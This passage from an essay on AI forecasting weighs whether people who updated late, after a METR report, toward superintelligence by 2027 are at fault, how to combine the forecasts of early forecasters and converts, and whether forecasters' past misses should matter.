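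Changing one's mind late is still a fault. A forecaster shouldn't expect her next revision to raise or lower her forecast on average. Suppose she is at 20% and knows that a coming report will move her to either 50% or 5%. Her current forecast is consistent only if she thinks the move to 50% has a one-in-three chance, because 1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 5% = 20%. If she thinks that move is nearly certain, she should already be close to 50%.

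Mowshowitz accuses many of those who moved of this. He asks, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" In his view, they should have updated months earlier on what the companies were already reporting. The accusation is less fair to people who distrusted the companies' own figures and were waiting for an outsider to check them, because the report gave them new information.

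The early forecasters and the converts now give fairly similar forecasts, so it makes little difference how much more weight the early forecasters get. The AI Futures Project gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, and Christiano gives superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, though the milestones and deadlines are not quite the same. If we take 50% for the project, weighting the two equally gives 42%, and trusting the project three times as much gives 46%. The choice between either of them and a forecaster who still says 5% matters far more, and that disagreement is mostly about whether automating AI research will quickly lead to everything else. Christiano's change of mind is only modest evidence on that point. Someone who hadn't changed their mind would ask, as Patel asked him, why AI revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled.

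#### Whether past misses matter

Mowshowitz thinks people should spend less time judging past forecasts. "Past predictive failures are not what is important", he writes, and what matters is what happens next. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a real possibility. He wants plans that would work if AI advances extremely fast in 2027 but would not collapse if it takes longer.

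For planning, he is largely right. A government should prepare urgently whether it gives superintelligence in 2027 a 20% or a 45% chance, so an argument over whose record deserves a ratio of 2 or 3 might not change what it does this month. People who can judge the methods in METR's report also have better evidence than anyone's record.

Most people can't do that, so they have to decide whom to believe. For them, past misses are some of the best information available, particularly when the forecaster has explained what went wrong. Records also give forecasters a reason to be careful. If nobody checked old forecasts, a person could predict every year that AGI will arrive the next year, or deny it every year, and lose nothing.
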